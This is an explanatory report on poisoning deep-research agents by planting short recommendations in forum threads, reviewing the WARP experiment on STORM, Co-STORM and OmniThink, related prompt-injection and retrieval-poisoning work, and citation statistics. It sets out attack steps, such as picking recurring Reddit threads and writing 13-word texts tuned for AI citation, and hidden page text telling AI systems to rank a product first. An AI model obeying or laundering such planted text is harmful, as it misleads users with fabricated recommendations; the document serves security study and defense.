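# Poisoning of deep-research agents through user-generated content

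## How a forum comment becomes a cited claim in a research report

A deep-research agent uses a language model to plan web searches, read many of the results and write a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, and academic groups have released open ones. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a commercial agent can reach hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes, far more than the user would open.

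Some of what a deep-research agent reads is user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages or parts of pages that ordinary users can write or edit, such as Reddit threads, wiki articles, reviews and video comments. Poisoning an agent through UGC means placing text on one of these pages so that the agent will repeat it. Most research concerns planted recommendations, which praise a product, a service or a claim.

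Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this route with a set of everyday questions, including one that asks for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. That question is a useful example because forum opinion is a large part of what a person asking it wants.

### From question to report

Luo and colleagues divide an agent's work into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, an open system built at Stanford that illustrates each stage.

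STORM starts by looking up Wikipedia articles on related topics and prompting the model to derive several perspectives from their tables of contents. For the Austin question, they might include that of a local food writer or a visitor on a budget. For each perspective, the model then plays both a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from the web. Each new question depends on the answers so far, and the original set-up allows up to five rounds.

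A question like "where do locals go for Oaxacan cooking?" may be too complicated for a search engine, so the model first splits it into simpler queries. Nobody outside the system knows these queries in advance, and they vary from run to run. STORM passes the search results through a rule-based filter modelled on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources. The model writes the expert's answer from the remaining sources, and STORM adds the ones it used to the pool of references for the final article.

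Suppose a thread on an Austin food forum turns up for many wordings of the question, and a stranger adds a sentence praising a particular restaurant. If the search returns the thread, and the returned text includes the new sentence, the praise enters the model's input alongside the views of genuine diners. The agent records all of this text under one web address, so an advertisement from a new user has the same source label as advice from a regular.

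Luo and colleagues observe that most systems leave judgments of credibility to the model, with no separate check on who wrote what. STORM then drafts an outline, revises it using the conversations, and writes the article section by section. For each section, it retrieves the most relevant documents from the pool and prompts the model to write with citations. A Reddit user's praise for a place can appear in the article as an impersonal sentence with a numbered citation.

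Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. A reader who follows the citation to check the claim finds the same comment and may take it as confirmation. Sometimes the citation points to a different source. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated runs with an invented restaurant, one report recommended the restaurant and cited the Reddit thread, while another praised it but cited the websites of two real competitors. Loose citation is an old weakness of these systems. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites a 2023 measurement of four AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

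*FORGE* (2026) explains that evidence an agent finds early also reshapes its research plan and so affects what it retrieves later. For example, an agent can find a restaurant's name in the first round of searches and search for that restaurant in the second. Commercial agents appear to work in broadly the same way. Google's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a cycle of planning, searching several sources and iterating. Outsiders can see which pages such a product cites, but not everything it read.

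### Snippets and full pages

A search engine returns each result with a title, an address and a snippet, which is an extract of about 25 words. An agent that "reads a page" may fetch the whole page or work from the snippet alone.

Agents often cannot open Reddit pages. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that the three open systems in Zhang and colleagues' study send, so by default those systems see only the search snippet. Other sites also limit agents to snippets. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) stored real search results for their tests and found that about 30% of the ordinary ones offered only the snippet, because of paywalls and barriers to automated reading.

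A planted sentence can have more influence when the model sees only a short snippet than when it sees the whole thread. Thirteen words added to a 25-word snippet make up about a third of what the model sees from that page. In a 1,000-word thread, they make up little more than 1%, and an agent that trims long pages may cut them before the model sees them.

Snippets favour the attacker in one respect, but the attacker does not write them. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, the search engine creates them automatically, mainly from the page's own text, and chooses what best relates to the particular search. The same thread can therefore have different snippets for different queries, and a comment far down the page may never appear in any of them. In their snippet tests, Zhang and colleagues add the planted text to the snippet directly. They therefore assume that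 the search engine would have selected the comment, which is probably generous for long threads.

Other researchers remove snippets from search results. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a search returns only titles, links and timestamps, so the agent must open a page to learn anything more.

### Planted evidence contains no instruction

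Two older lines of security research look similar to this problem, and people often run them together with it.

Prompt injection is text in a retrieved page that gives the model instructions. A restaurant's website might include a line, hidden from human visitors, that tells AI systems to rank the restaurant first. The attack works when the model treats data as a command. Defenders can scan pages for commands or train models to ignore any that come from the web.

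A planted recommendation contains no instructions to detect. It is a statement about a restaurant, on a page full of similar statements. Bi and colleagues make the same point about their test pages, which manipulate only factual evidence. Luo and colleagues go further and argue that treating the security of research agents as a special case of prompt injection is insufficient, because the whole purpose of such an agent is to draw conclusions from retrieved data. A model that takes the planted comment into account is performing its intended task, but poorly.

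In a small test, Chen and colleagues hid text in the machine-readable parts of otherwise harmless pages, phrased either as orders to the agent or as third-person pseudo-evidence. Gemini-3-Flash recommended the attacker's product in 1 of 44 cases with the orders and in 8 of 44 with the pseudo-evidence. None of the other twelve models recommended it in more than 2 of 44 cases with the pseudo-evidence, so the gap is specific to Gemini-3-Flash. Still, it shows that resistance to planted commands does not guarantee resistance to planted facts.

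The other neighbour is the poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system looks up passages in a store of documents, such as a company's manuals, and hands them to the model before it answers. An attacker who slips a false document into the store succeeds if the system retrieves it for the target question and the model then relies on it. Researchers have shown repeatedly that this can work, but Luo and colleagues list three assumptions behind much of that work that fail on the open web:

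- The attacker knows the question. An agent writes its own queries, so an outsider knows the topic at most.
- The attacker can study the retrieval software. A commercial search engine offers no such access.
- Retrieval happens once. An agent searches many times, which can bury a single planted text among other sources or, if that text influences the plan, spread its effect.

Zhang and colleagues point to a more basic difference. RAG attacks generally assume that the attacker can write to the document store, which is often unrealistic for a private collection, whereas anyone with an account can post on Reddit. However, an attacker who posts on the open web has no guarantee that the agent will ever retrieve the post.

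### Why marketers care

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari et al., 2023) introduced the term by analogy with search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of getting a page ranked higher in a list of links. An AI answer may contain no such list. It combines several sources into one text and gives readers much less reason to visit any of them, so businesses that depend on being found online now want to appear in the answer itself.

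Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether rewriting a page could get it cited. They assembled 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each, and rewrote one of the five pages using one of nine methods. Their main measure was the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the page, with less weight given to later sentences. Adding quotations worked best, raising the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. The now common marketing claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) can raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from this study.

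Martinez's objection to how people use that figure is convincing. The rewritten page was already among the five documents given to the model, so the experiment could measure how much of the answer a page gets once the system has found it, but not whether the system would find it. The five pages' shares also add up to 100%, so when one page gains, the others together lose the same amount. When the researchers added source citations to pages, the page in fifth place gained 115% and the page in first place lost 30%. Across the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique with a stable, long-term effect across platforms on whether AI systems discover a page.

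A marketer who takes that seriously has a reason to spend less effort on the company website and more on posting to sites that agents already search. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026) quotes forum moderators who accuse sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of doing this. The evidence that it is profitable is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found case studies and anecdotal reports by marketers who credit AI-focused optimization with higher profits, but marketers have an interest in saying so.

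Martinez proposes distinguishing legitimate GEO from manipulation by truthfulness, preservation of meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions. A restaurant that puts a clearer menu on its own site meets these criteria. An owner who poses as a customer to praise the restaurant on a forum fails on disclosure, even if the praise is accurate.

### What an attacker can do

How worrying a result is depends on what the experimenters let the attacker do. Luo and colleagues grade attackers from C0 (no adversary) to C6 (control of the supply chain of search and crawling services). Three levels matter for planted recommendations.

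| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies that assume it, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Publish new pages, without control over their ranking | 23 |
| C2 | Edit or comment on other people's pages that agents often retrieve | 3 |
| C3 | Place entries directly in the search results, for instance through advertisements or a compromised search tool | 2 |

At C1, an attacker who publishes a new web page about an Austin restaurant must get it to rank above established food guides for queries the attacker cannot see. This is sometimes possible. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and seeded the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. We cannot estimate from one case how often such attempts fail.

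Commenting on an existing thread (C2) avoids the competition for search ranking, because the search engine has already ranked the page and the comment gets whatever position the page holds. Zhang and colleagues mention that conventional SEO is an industry worth more than $80 billion a year, which suggests how hard it is to earn that position from scratch. The commenter needs only an account and a sentence. The comment also appears under the site's name, so the report will cite reddit.com rather than a domain registered last week, and a rule that screens out new or obscure websites will not exclude it. Researchers say such a page has a low content-injection barrier, meaning that an outsider can easily publish under the source's name.

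A planted comment can affect a report only if the agent's search returns the thread. Search engines take time to index a new comment and may later drop the page, and moderators may delete the comment. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted posts survive real moderation, so the effort needed to keep one in place is unknown.

An attacker at C3 faces none of these obstacles, and tests that insert text directly into the results provide little evidence of how often someone who can only post comments would get text there.

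### What the rates measure

Researchers count success at different points along the path from comment to report. The main rates are these.

| Rate | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | The search returns the altered text to the agent | All attacked runs |
| Citation rate | The report cites the altered page, whether or not it names the planted item | All reports |
| Mention rate | The report names the planted item | All reports |
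| Conditional citation or mention rate | The same events | Only runs with exposure |
| Endorsement rate | The agent recommends the planted item to the user | Depends on the study |
| Top-pick rate | The report ranks the planted item first | All reports |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Whatever the study defines as success | Depends on the study |

These events can occur separately. A report may cite the Austin thread for its parking advice without naming the planted restaurant. It may mention the restaurant only to warn that no other source confirms it exists. Or it may recommend the restaurant but rank it fourth, behind three real ones.

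Exposure and mention are linked by simple arithmetic. Any mention happens either in a run with exposure or in a run without it, so

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention given no exposure).

If no report names the item without exposure, the last term is zero and the identity becomes

**Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure).**

Suppose the agent retrieves the altered thread in 60 of 100 runs, and 30 of those 60 reports name the restaurant. The exposure rate is 60%, the conditional mention rate 50% and the mention rate 30%. Zhang and colleagues observed no mentions without exposure, as expected, because the restaurant is fictitious and the model could not learn of it elsewhere. The model could mention a real restaurant without exposure, since it might know the name from its training or find it on an unaltered page. The researchers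 would then have to subtract the mentions that occur with no attack.

Even specialists can mix up these quantities. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that reports cited the attacker's content in 38–51% of cases, but in their introduction and results they give the same range as the mention rate conditional on exposure. Over all runs of that test, the mention rate was 22–37% and the citation rate 34–61%, depending on the system. Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's version in their survey, although they also count more than ten incompatible measures of success in 34 studies and warn against direct comparison.

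Two studies can also use the same word for different things. Bi and colleagues consider only runs in which the agent saw the fake brand, and they count an endorsement whenever the final answer frames the brand positively, even as "worth considering". Chen and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether the answer recommends the attacker's target. They also assume that every relevant search returns at least one of the attacker's pages, so their ASR resembles a rate conditional on retrieval, though the name does not show it. If such a test produced an ASR of 30%, but in practice searches returned the planted page in only one run out of five, the attack would succeed in about 6% of runs.

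## Counts of how often agents retrieve and cite user-written pages

Before testing any attack, Zhang and colleagues ran deep-research agents on the unaltered web and counted how many retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content.

They began with 230 questions on 199 topics and had GPT-5.1 rephrase each one ten times, varying the formality, urgency and geographic detail. To limit the cost, they randomly selected 11 topic groups, with 176 questions in all. The topics include Mexican restaurants near Austin, how to cancel Xfinity internet service, which cryptocurrency to buy, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and supplements for weight loss.

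### What three open systems retrieved

Zhang and colleagues put these questions to STORM and two other academic systems, Co-STORM and OmniThink. In Co-STORM, several agents hold a discussion, while OmniThink builds and expands a tree of subtopics. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and searched Google through a service called Serper. The researchers logged every URL each system retrieved, including those that never appeared in a report.

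| System | Pages retrieved per question | UGC share of retrieved pages | Reddit's share of that UGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 66.1% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 53.7% |

Reddit supplies about 12% of all retrieved pages in each system (the product of the last two columns). OmniThink's higher UGC share comes from YouTube, which supplies 30.7% of its user-written pages but only about 7% of the other systems'. Although its UGC share is higher, OmniThink retrieves only about 1.4 user-written pages per question, compared with about 5.3 for STORM, so STORM has more chances to pick up an altered page.

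Zhang and colleagues count a page as UGC if it belongs to one of eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium or Quora. This leaves out much user-written content, including review sites such as Yelp and companies' customer forums. The researchers print three sources for one STORM report on cancelling Xfinity, which was written without any attack. Two are pages on forums.xfinity.com, but none of the three counts as UGC under the eight-site rule.

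The rule also counts some pages that an attacker could not easily use. A stranger can comment under someone else's YouTube video or Medium article but cannot edit the video or article, and nobody can add to a locked Reddit thread. For local and customer-service questions, the pages the rule misses probably cause more error than the ones it should not count.

The choice of topics raises the share of user-written pages, because Zhang and colleagues picked questions that were likely to bring up such pages and for which a manipulated answer could cause harm. They expect user-generated content to matter much less for factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

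Even so, that choice may have only a modest effect. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries on 11 subjects to Google. Social media and forums supplied 13.4% of the ordinary first-page results, and Reddit appeared for 42% of the queries. The two studies group websites differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. But an agent that relies on Google will find forum posts on many subjects, even when nobody chose those subjects to produce such results.

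### The same pages come up for related questions

An attacker who edits one thread needs that thread to come up again when the next person asks. Zhang and colleagues' counts of repeated pages give a measure of this, the page's recurrence. For a page *u* and a group *G* of related questions,

**recurrence(u, G) = number of questions in G for which the agent retrieves u ÷ number of questions in G.**

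If a thread on an Austin food forum comes up for four of the 11 restaurant questions, its recurrence is 4/11, or about 36%. If the next user's question resembles those 11, 36% is also a rough estimate of the exposure rate for an attacker who alters only that thread.

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if the agent retrieves it for at least two questions in a group. For each of the three systems, at least 10 of the 11 groups had at least one recurring user-written page. STORM retrieved 163 such pages in total, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40.

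A page needs to appear for only two questions in a group to count as recurring, which is easier in a large group. The largest group, Xfinity, has 33 questions and the most recurring pages in every system (48 in STORM). But the subject also matters. In STORM, the dating-app group has 24 recurring pages from 11 questions, while the weight-loss group has only one from 22. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites dominate the results for weight loss.

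The paper's introduction gives the highest recurrence as 48%, which matches a page that STORM retrieved for 16 of the 33 Xfinity questions. The paper's counts seem to imply a higher maximum, because OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions, and the group of questions comparing two vacuum cleaners has only 11.

All these figures come from questions that a language model produced by rewording a few originals. Real users' questions vary more. One person looking for Mexican food in Austin may want a vegetarian menu and another a table for twelve on a Sunday, so their searches may lead to different threads. The same threads therefore probably recur less often across real users' questions.

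Many pages that recur in one system also recur in another. STORM shares 37 of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages and 23 of OmniThink's 40. Zhang and colleagues measure this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. It is about 0.20 for Co-STORM with either of the other systems and 0.125 for STORM with OmniThink. The values look low partly because STORM's list is much longer than the others.

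One altered thread could therefore affect several systems if they search the same way. These three systems share a search service and a language model, and STORM and Co-STORM also share much of their code. The overlap among the three is weak evidence about an agent that uses a different search index.

### What the commercial products cite

For commercial agents, outsiders can count only citations. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini-deep-research) and Gemini Deep Research (December 2025 preview) the same 176 questions.

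| System | Citations per report | Citations of UGC | UGC share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.2 | 924 of 4,956 | 18.6% |
| Co-STORM | 11.1 | 329 of 1,945 | 16.9% |
| OmniThink | 2.4 | 81 of 428 | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 29.3 | 623 of 5,157 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.2 | 3 of 748 | 0.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the open systems do not systematically filter out UGC while writing, because UGC makes up about the same share of their citations as of the pages they retrieve. STORM's results add little support, since it cites 99% of the pages it retrieves. OmniThink cites only 41% of its retrieved pages, and its UGC share falls from 23.4% of retrieved pages to 18.9% of citations.

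Gemini's UGC citations go mainly to Reddit (58.1%) and YouTube (31.9%). Gemini cited 102 user-written pages for more than one question each, including at least one page in each of the 11 groups. It cited a single YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 questions. Zhang and colleagues give that group 22 questions in their text and 33 in their appendix, so Gemini cited the video for either 86% or 58% of the group's questions.

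OpenAI cited three user-generated pages, two on Medium and one on Wikipedia. Nearly all its other citations were to government sources, official product pages and established media such as Forbes.

OpenAI's agent cites far fewer pages than Gemini, but that cannot explain the gap in UGC citations. At Gemini's rate, its 748 citations would include about 90 to UGC. Lack of permission is also an unlikely cause, because Reddit has licensing deals with both companies, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025).

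Zhang and colleagues think that OpenAI probably filters sources by quality. Its search tool may also return fewer forum pages, or the agent may read forum pages and then cite more reputable sources. A Reddit comment cannot directly reach an agent that never retrieves Reddit pages, but an agent that reads a Reddit thread and cites Forbes can still pick up a planted name, and its citations would not show where the name came from.

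### Later counts, and how quickly they change

Two audits from the University of Illinois also found that OpenAI models very rarely cited forums. They tested ordinary web search, which does less work per question than deep research. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) turned posts from 20 advice communities on Reddit into short questions and put 1,000 of them to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Although every question came from Reddit, only 18 of the 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit. The models cited institutional sites such as irs.gov and mayoclinic.org much more often.

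In the other audit, Huang and colleagues found that 0.1% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with search were to social media and forums. The share was 8.5% for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the companies in a larger collection of answers, gathered for 651 queries between 24 June and 21 September 2026. Gemini cited 10.1 pages per answer, and Reddit alone accounted for 13% of its citations. ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer, and 64% of its citations went to the brands' own websites. ChatGPT's preference for company websites would help explain a low share of forum citations, even if it has no rule against citing forums.

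OpenAI's agent has not always avoided Reddit, though. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) compared Google's and OpenAI's deep-research tools on writing academic surveys, a task for which forum posts are poor evidence. Both tools tended to include links to Facebook and Reddit. The evaluation covered few reports and earlier versions of both products, so it adds to Zhang and colleagues' count but does not provide a comparable estimate.

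Marketing firms also track citations in the consumer apps. They sell advice on visibility in AI answers and choose which questions to test, so their figures are best treated as leads to check. SaaS Intelligence, a marketing newsletter, reported that Reddit made up over 5% of ChatGPT's citations in January 2026 and 0.1% of Gemini's, the reverse of the pattern in deep research. Figures for the same month from the marketing firm Tinuiti, reported by MediaPost, show a difference between two Google products: Reddit made up 44% of the social-media citations in AI Overviews and 5% of those in Gemini.

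The shares can also change abruptly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports a count by the tracking firm Promptwatch in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86.4% to an average of 0.52% in mid-August. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could be responsible. However, *The August Citation Shift* (2026) by Brandlight, another firm that tracks AI answers, reports a fall of 88.9% in ChatGPT in a single week, which makes a fault in Promptwatch's data a less likely explanation.

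If the fall was real, a product can stop citing a platform within days and can presumably resume just as fast. The 0.4% figure for OpenAI Deep Research comes from one version and one set of questions, so it is a poor reason to assume that a later version is safe.

### How easily outsiders can publish on the cited sites

A list of eight sites only roughly separates the sources that outsiders can write on from those they cannot. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, graded sources by their content-injection barrier instead. They asked AI search services about the positions of political parties and sorted the cited sites into five classes:

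- **Primary:** sites run by the party in question.
- **Opponent:** sites run by rival parties.
- **Low-barrier:** platforms such as Reddit and X, personal blogs, and other sites whose owners can publish whatever they like.
- **Medium-barrier:** news media and companies, which have some editorial process.
- **High-barrier:** universities and governments.

Two AI models classified each publisher from the page's address and the domain's registration record, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. The low-barrier class is broader than user-generated content because it also includes new websites that an attacker sets up. The barrier does not measure how hard it is to get those sites ranked.

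In September 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, 20 questions about each of 14 parties in the United States and Japan. They put every question to each model five times, collecting 4,200 answers. Low-barrier sites supplied 30.9% of Gemini's citations for American parties and 19.9% for Japanese parties. They supplied 7.2% of GPT-5's citations for Japanese parties.

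According to the paper's introduction, low-barrier sources make up about 30% of citations, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this as a general finding about political queries. The detailed results support it only for Gemini's American answers. For American parties, 92.1% of GPT-5's citations are to primary, medium-barrier or high-barrier sources, so low-barrier sites account for at most about 8%.

In May 2026, the same group repeated the study with new questions. For *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026) collected 3,861 answers about 13 parties. GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from low-barrier sites in either country, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% for the United States and 17.2% for Japan. The questions and the Gemini version had both changed, so the lower figures do not establish a trend. The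 difference between the two companies' models appears in both years, and also in the answers to Zhang and colleagues' much less political questions.

In the 2026 study, the researchers also looked for the cause of this mix of sources. They could not see the services' own search results, so they compared the citations with the top ten results from Brave, an independent search engine. They conclude that the search stage, including the queries the model writes, shapes the mix more than the model's choice among the results does.

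In Claude's answers about the American ruling party, the share of primary sources among its citations differed from the share in Brave's search results by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-5, the average difference ranged from 22 to 50 points, depending on the country and the type of party. GPT-5 may use a search engine that returns different pages from Brave's, or it may get similar pages but cite them more selectively. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the cause of OpenAI's low share of primary sources remains unknown.

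### Cited often, reflected weakly

Both studies by Mochizuki and colleagues found that easily written sources contribute less to the answer than their number of citations suggests. For each citation, the researchers compared every sentence of the answer with every sentence of the cited page. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, and kept the best match:

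**similarity(answer, page) = the highest cosine similarity between any sentence of the answer and any sentence of the page.**

In the 2025 study, a score of 0.9 or more counts as a strong match and anything below 0.8 as a weak one. Low-barrier and medium-barrier sources were concentrated among the weak matches, while the parties' own sites and high-barrier sources dominated the strong ones.

The follow-up adjusted the thresholds for each language and found similar results, except in Claude's American answers. In GPT-5's Japanese answers, for example, the parties' own sites made up 42.1% of weakly matching citations and 89.2% of strongly matching ones. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that AI summaries for general search queries under-used cited social media and forum pages by up to 22 percentage points.

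A planted recommendation could still succeed under these conditions. The attacker needs the report to repeat a name, and the report can do that even if the rest of the sentence is nothing like the comment.

Differences in style may also explain part of the weak matching. Goyal and colleagues studied Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, and found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments but 0.06% of the text in the answers. A system that rewrites "I took my parents here and they loved it" as "the restaurant is popular with families" has used the comment, but the similarity score between the two may be low.

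An agent that retrieves a thread may still not use a particular comment in it. In Reddit Answers, a comment's score was the strongest predictor of whether it was selected, and earlier comments and direct replies to the original post also had an advantage. A new comment from an unknown account starts with almost no votes and arrives late. Other agents may choose differently, and counts of retrieved pages do not show which comments a model saw. A UGC share of 20% therefore shows how often an agent visits places where strangers can write. Poisoning through UGC requires such visits, but the share does not measure how often it would work.

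## The poisoning experiment on three open research systems

An agent may read a forum thread and ignore the recommendations in it, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents repeat them. They added short recommendations for invented products to pages that STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink retrieve, then searched the finished reports for the products' names. They call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

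The researchers posted the paper on 22 May 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, and most press accounts describe that version. A later revision has the same headline rates, adds a study of questions about supplements and makes more careful claims. In May, the researchers wrote that one altered page can influence an agent's output across a whole group of related questions, but in the revision they write only that it may do so for several.

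### Adding the text after retrieval

WARP has three stages. The attacker finds a user-written page that keeps appearing in searches on a topic, writes a short passage that fits both the topic and the page, and posts it as any other user would. The attacker has no access to the search engine, the model or its prompts, and does not know how users will word their questions.

The researchers thought it would be unethical to post false recommendations on the real web, so they built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between an agent and its search service. The agent sends a real query and the service returns real results. GEOSTORM compares the address of each result with a list of target pages. It adds the planted text to the end of any matching page's content, leaves the other results unchanged, and passes them all to the agent.

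An attack in GEOSTORM can therefore fail, as it can on the live web, because the agent's searches never return the page. Some other tests rule this out. In SafeSearch, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues describe, the testers insert one unreliable website into the real search results, so every agent receives it.

The agents in WARP ran live searches, and only the added text was artificial. The survey by Luo and colleagues understates how realistic the experiment was by classing it with studies of an offline or simulated collection of pages. By the survey's own definitions, WARP belongs with the studies that insert controlled content into real results.

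GEOSTORM cannot intercept the searches that OpenAI's and Google's agents run on the companies' own servers, so the experiment covers only the three open systems. Tom's Guide correctly concludes in *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* that the results do not prove that anyone has fooled a particular consumer chatbot.

### The planted text and the target pages

For each topic, GPT-4o-mini invented a product and wrote a paragraph of 80 to 120 words promoting it. The inventions include BananaCoin, a cryptocurrency; SilverPath, a dating app for divorced men over 50; CancelEase, a service for cancelling Xfinity contracts; and Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The model then rewrote the paragraph to make AI systems more likely to cite it and compressed the result to about 13 words.

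The model's prompt for the first draft contained every test question on the topic, and its prompt for the rewrite contained 80% of them. A real attacker would know the topic but not the questions. I doubt this matters much for the 13-word texts, though, because 13 words leave little room for more than the topic, the product's name and some praise.

The choice of target pages probably matters more. The researchers first ran the agents without any attack, logged the pages they retrieved, and picked targets from those logs. In the May version, they argued that an attacker could find the same pages with an ordinary search engine. In the revision, they acknowledge that an agent splits a question into its own queries and may get different pages, and give this as their reason for using the logs. An attacker who has to guess would sometimes choose a page that the agent rarely retrieves.

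Attackers can learn what the open systems retrieve more easily than what the commercial ones do, because anyone can run the open systems. Hal Triedman, one of the paper's authors, told the digital investigations publication Indicator that a run costs an attacker about two cents. But a commercial agent with a different search index may retrieve different pages from those in STORM's logs.

The May version doesn't make clear whether the one-page attack used one target page for a whole topic or a separate one for each question. It describes the target in one passage as the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often across the topic, and in another as the top recurring page "per query". If the target was chosen separately for each question, a single fixed thread would probably reach fewer of a topic's questions than the exposure rates in the experiment suggest.

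### What 13 added words achieved

In the main test, GEOSTORM added the text to the search snippet, which is normally the only part of a Reddit page these systems receive. The researchers altered one page, up to three pages, or every retrieved page from one community, such as a subreddit. All figures are percentages.

| System | Pages altered | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Citation given exposure | Mention given exposure |
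|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 100.0 | 50.6 |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1 | 66.1 | 40.9 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| Co-STORM | Whole community | 66.7 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| STORM | One | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 48.6 |
| STORM | Three | 87.5 | 64.6 | 45.8 | 73.8 | 52.4 |
| STORM | Whole community | 90.3 | 72.9 | 51.4 | 80.8 | 56.9 |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 60.0 | 37.8 |
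| OmniThink | Three | 78.7 | 52.5 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| OmniThink | Whole community | 86.4 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 46.2 | 23.1 |

With one altered page, the exposure rate and the mention rate given exposure multiply to the overall mention rate:

- Co-STORM: 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%
- STORM: 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.1% (37.0% if one multiplies the rounded figures)
- OmniThink: 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7%

One altered page was therefore enough to put a nonexistent product into a fifth to just over a third of the reports. In a typical run with exposure, the planted words made up about 0.1% of all the words the search engine returned for Co-STORM, 0.6% for STORM, and 3.1% for OmniThink, the system that named the product least often.

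In the May version, the researchers write that the bottleneck is exposure, not persuasion. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but not of mentions. Co-STORM's mention rate would have risen from 30.7% to 50.6% if it had retrieved the page in every run, and to 60.6% if it had named the product every time it retrieved the page. Getting from exposure to a mention was also the harder step in the other two systems. STORM had no exposure in 24% of its runs and OmniThink in 43%, but 51% of STORM's exposed runs and 62% of OmniThink's produced no mention.

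Altering three pages instead of one added 9 to 11 percentage points to the mention rate in each system. In OmniThink, most of the gain came from higher exposure. In Co-STORM, exposure rose only slightly, but exposed reports mentioned the product more often, perhaps because some runs returned the recommendation from more than one page.

Altering a whole community instead of three pages raised the mention rate further only in STORM. It stayed the same in Co-STORM and fell to 20.0% in OmniThink, even though OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%. To do this on a real subreddit, an attacker would have to post in many threads and would be much more likely to be noticed.

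Small differences in the table mean little. Co-STORM's one-page percentages come from 127 runs, of which 77 had exposure. Of those 77, 39 named the product, a rate of 50.6% with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 62%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the questions on a topic are rewordings of one another and share the same planted text. These results therefore don't establish that Co-STORM is more likely than STORM to name the product after exposure.

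Mentions also varied in strength. One Co-STORM report presented SilverPath as the top choice for divorced men over 50, ahead of Hinge, OkCupid and Match.com. A STORM report on cancelling Xfinity noted only that some customers had turned to services like CancelEase. Both count as mentions, so the endorsement rate must be lower than the mention rate, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

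Even the weaker kind can mislead, because "some customers" reads like a summary of several people's experiences when it was based only on one planted sentence.

### The 38–51% figure

Reports of the experiment usually quote a mention rate of 38–51%. This range, from the last column of the table, is for one altered page and counts only the runs in which the system was exposed to it. Over all runs, the mention rate was 22–37%.

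In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues wrongly call it a citation rate. They also use that term for the 30–53% they report for a heavier attack, but that figure is a mention rate given exposure, from a test with full Reddit threads.

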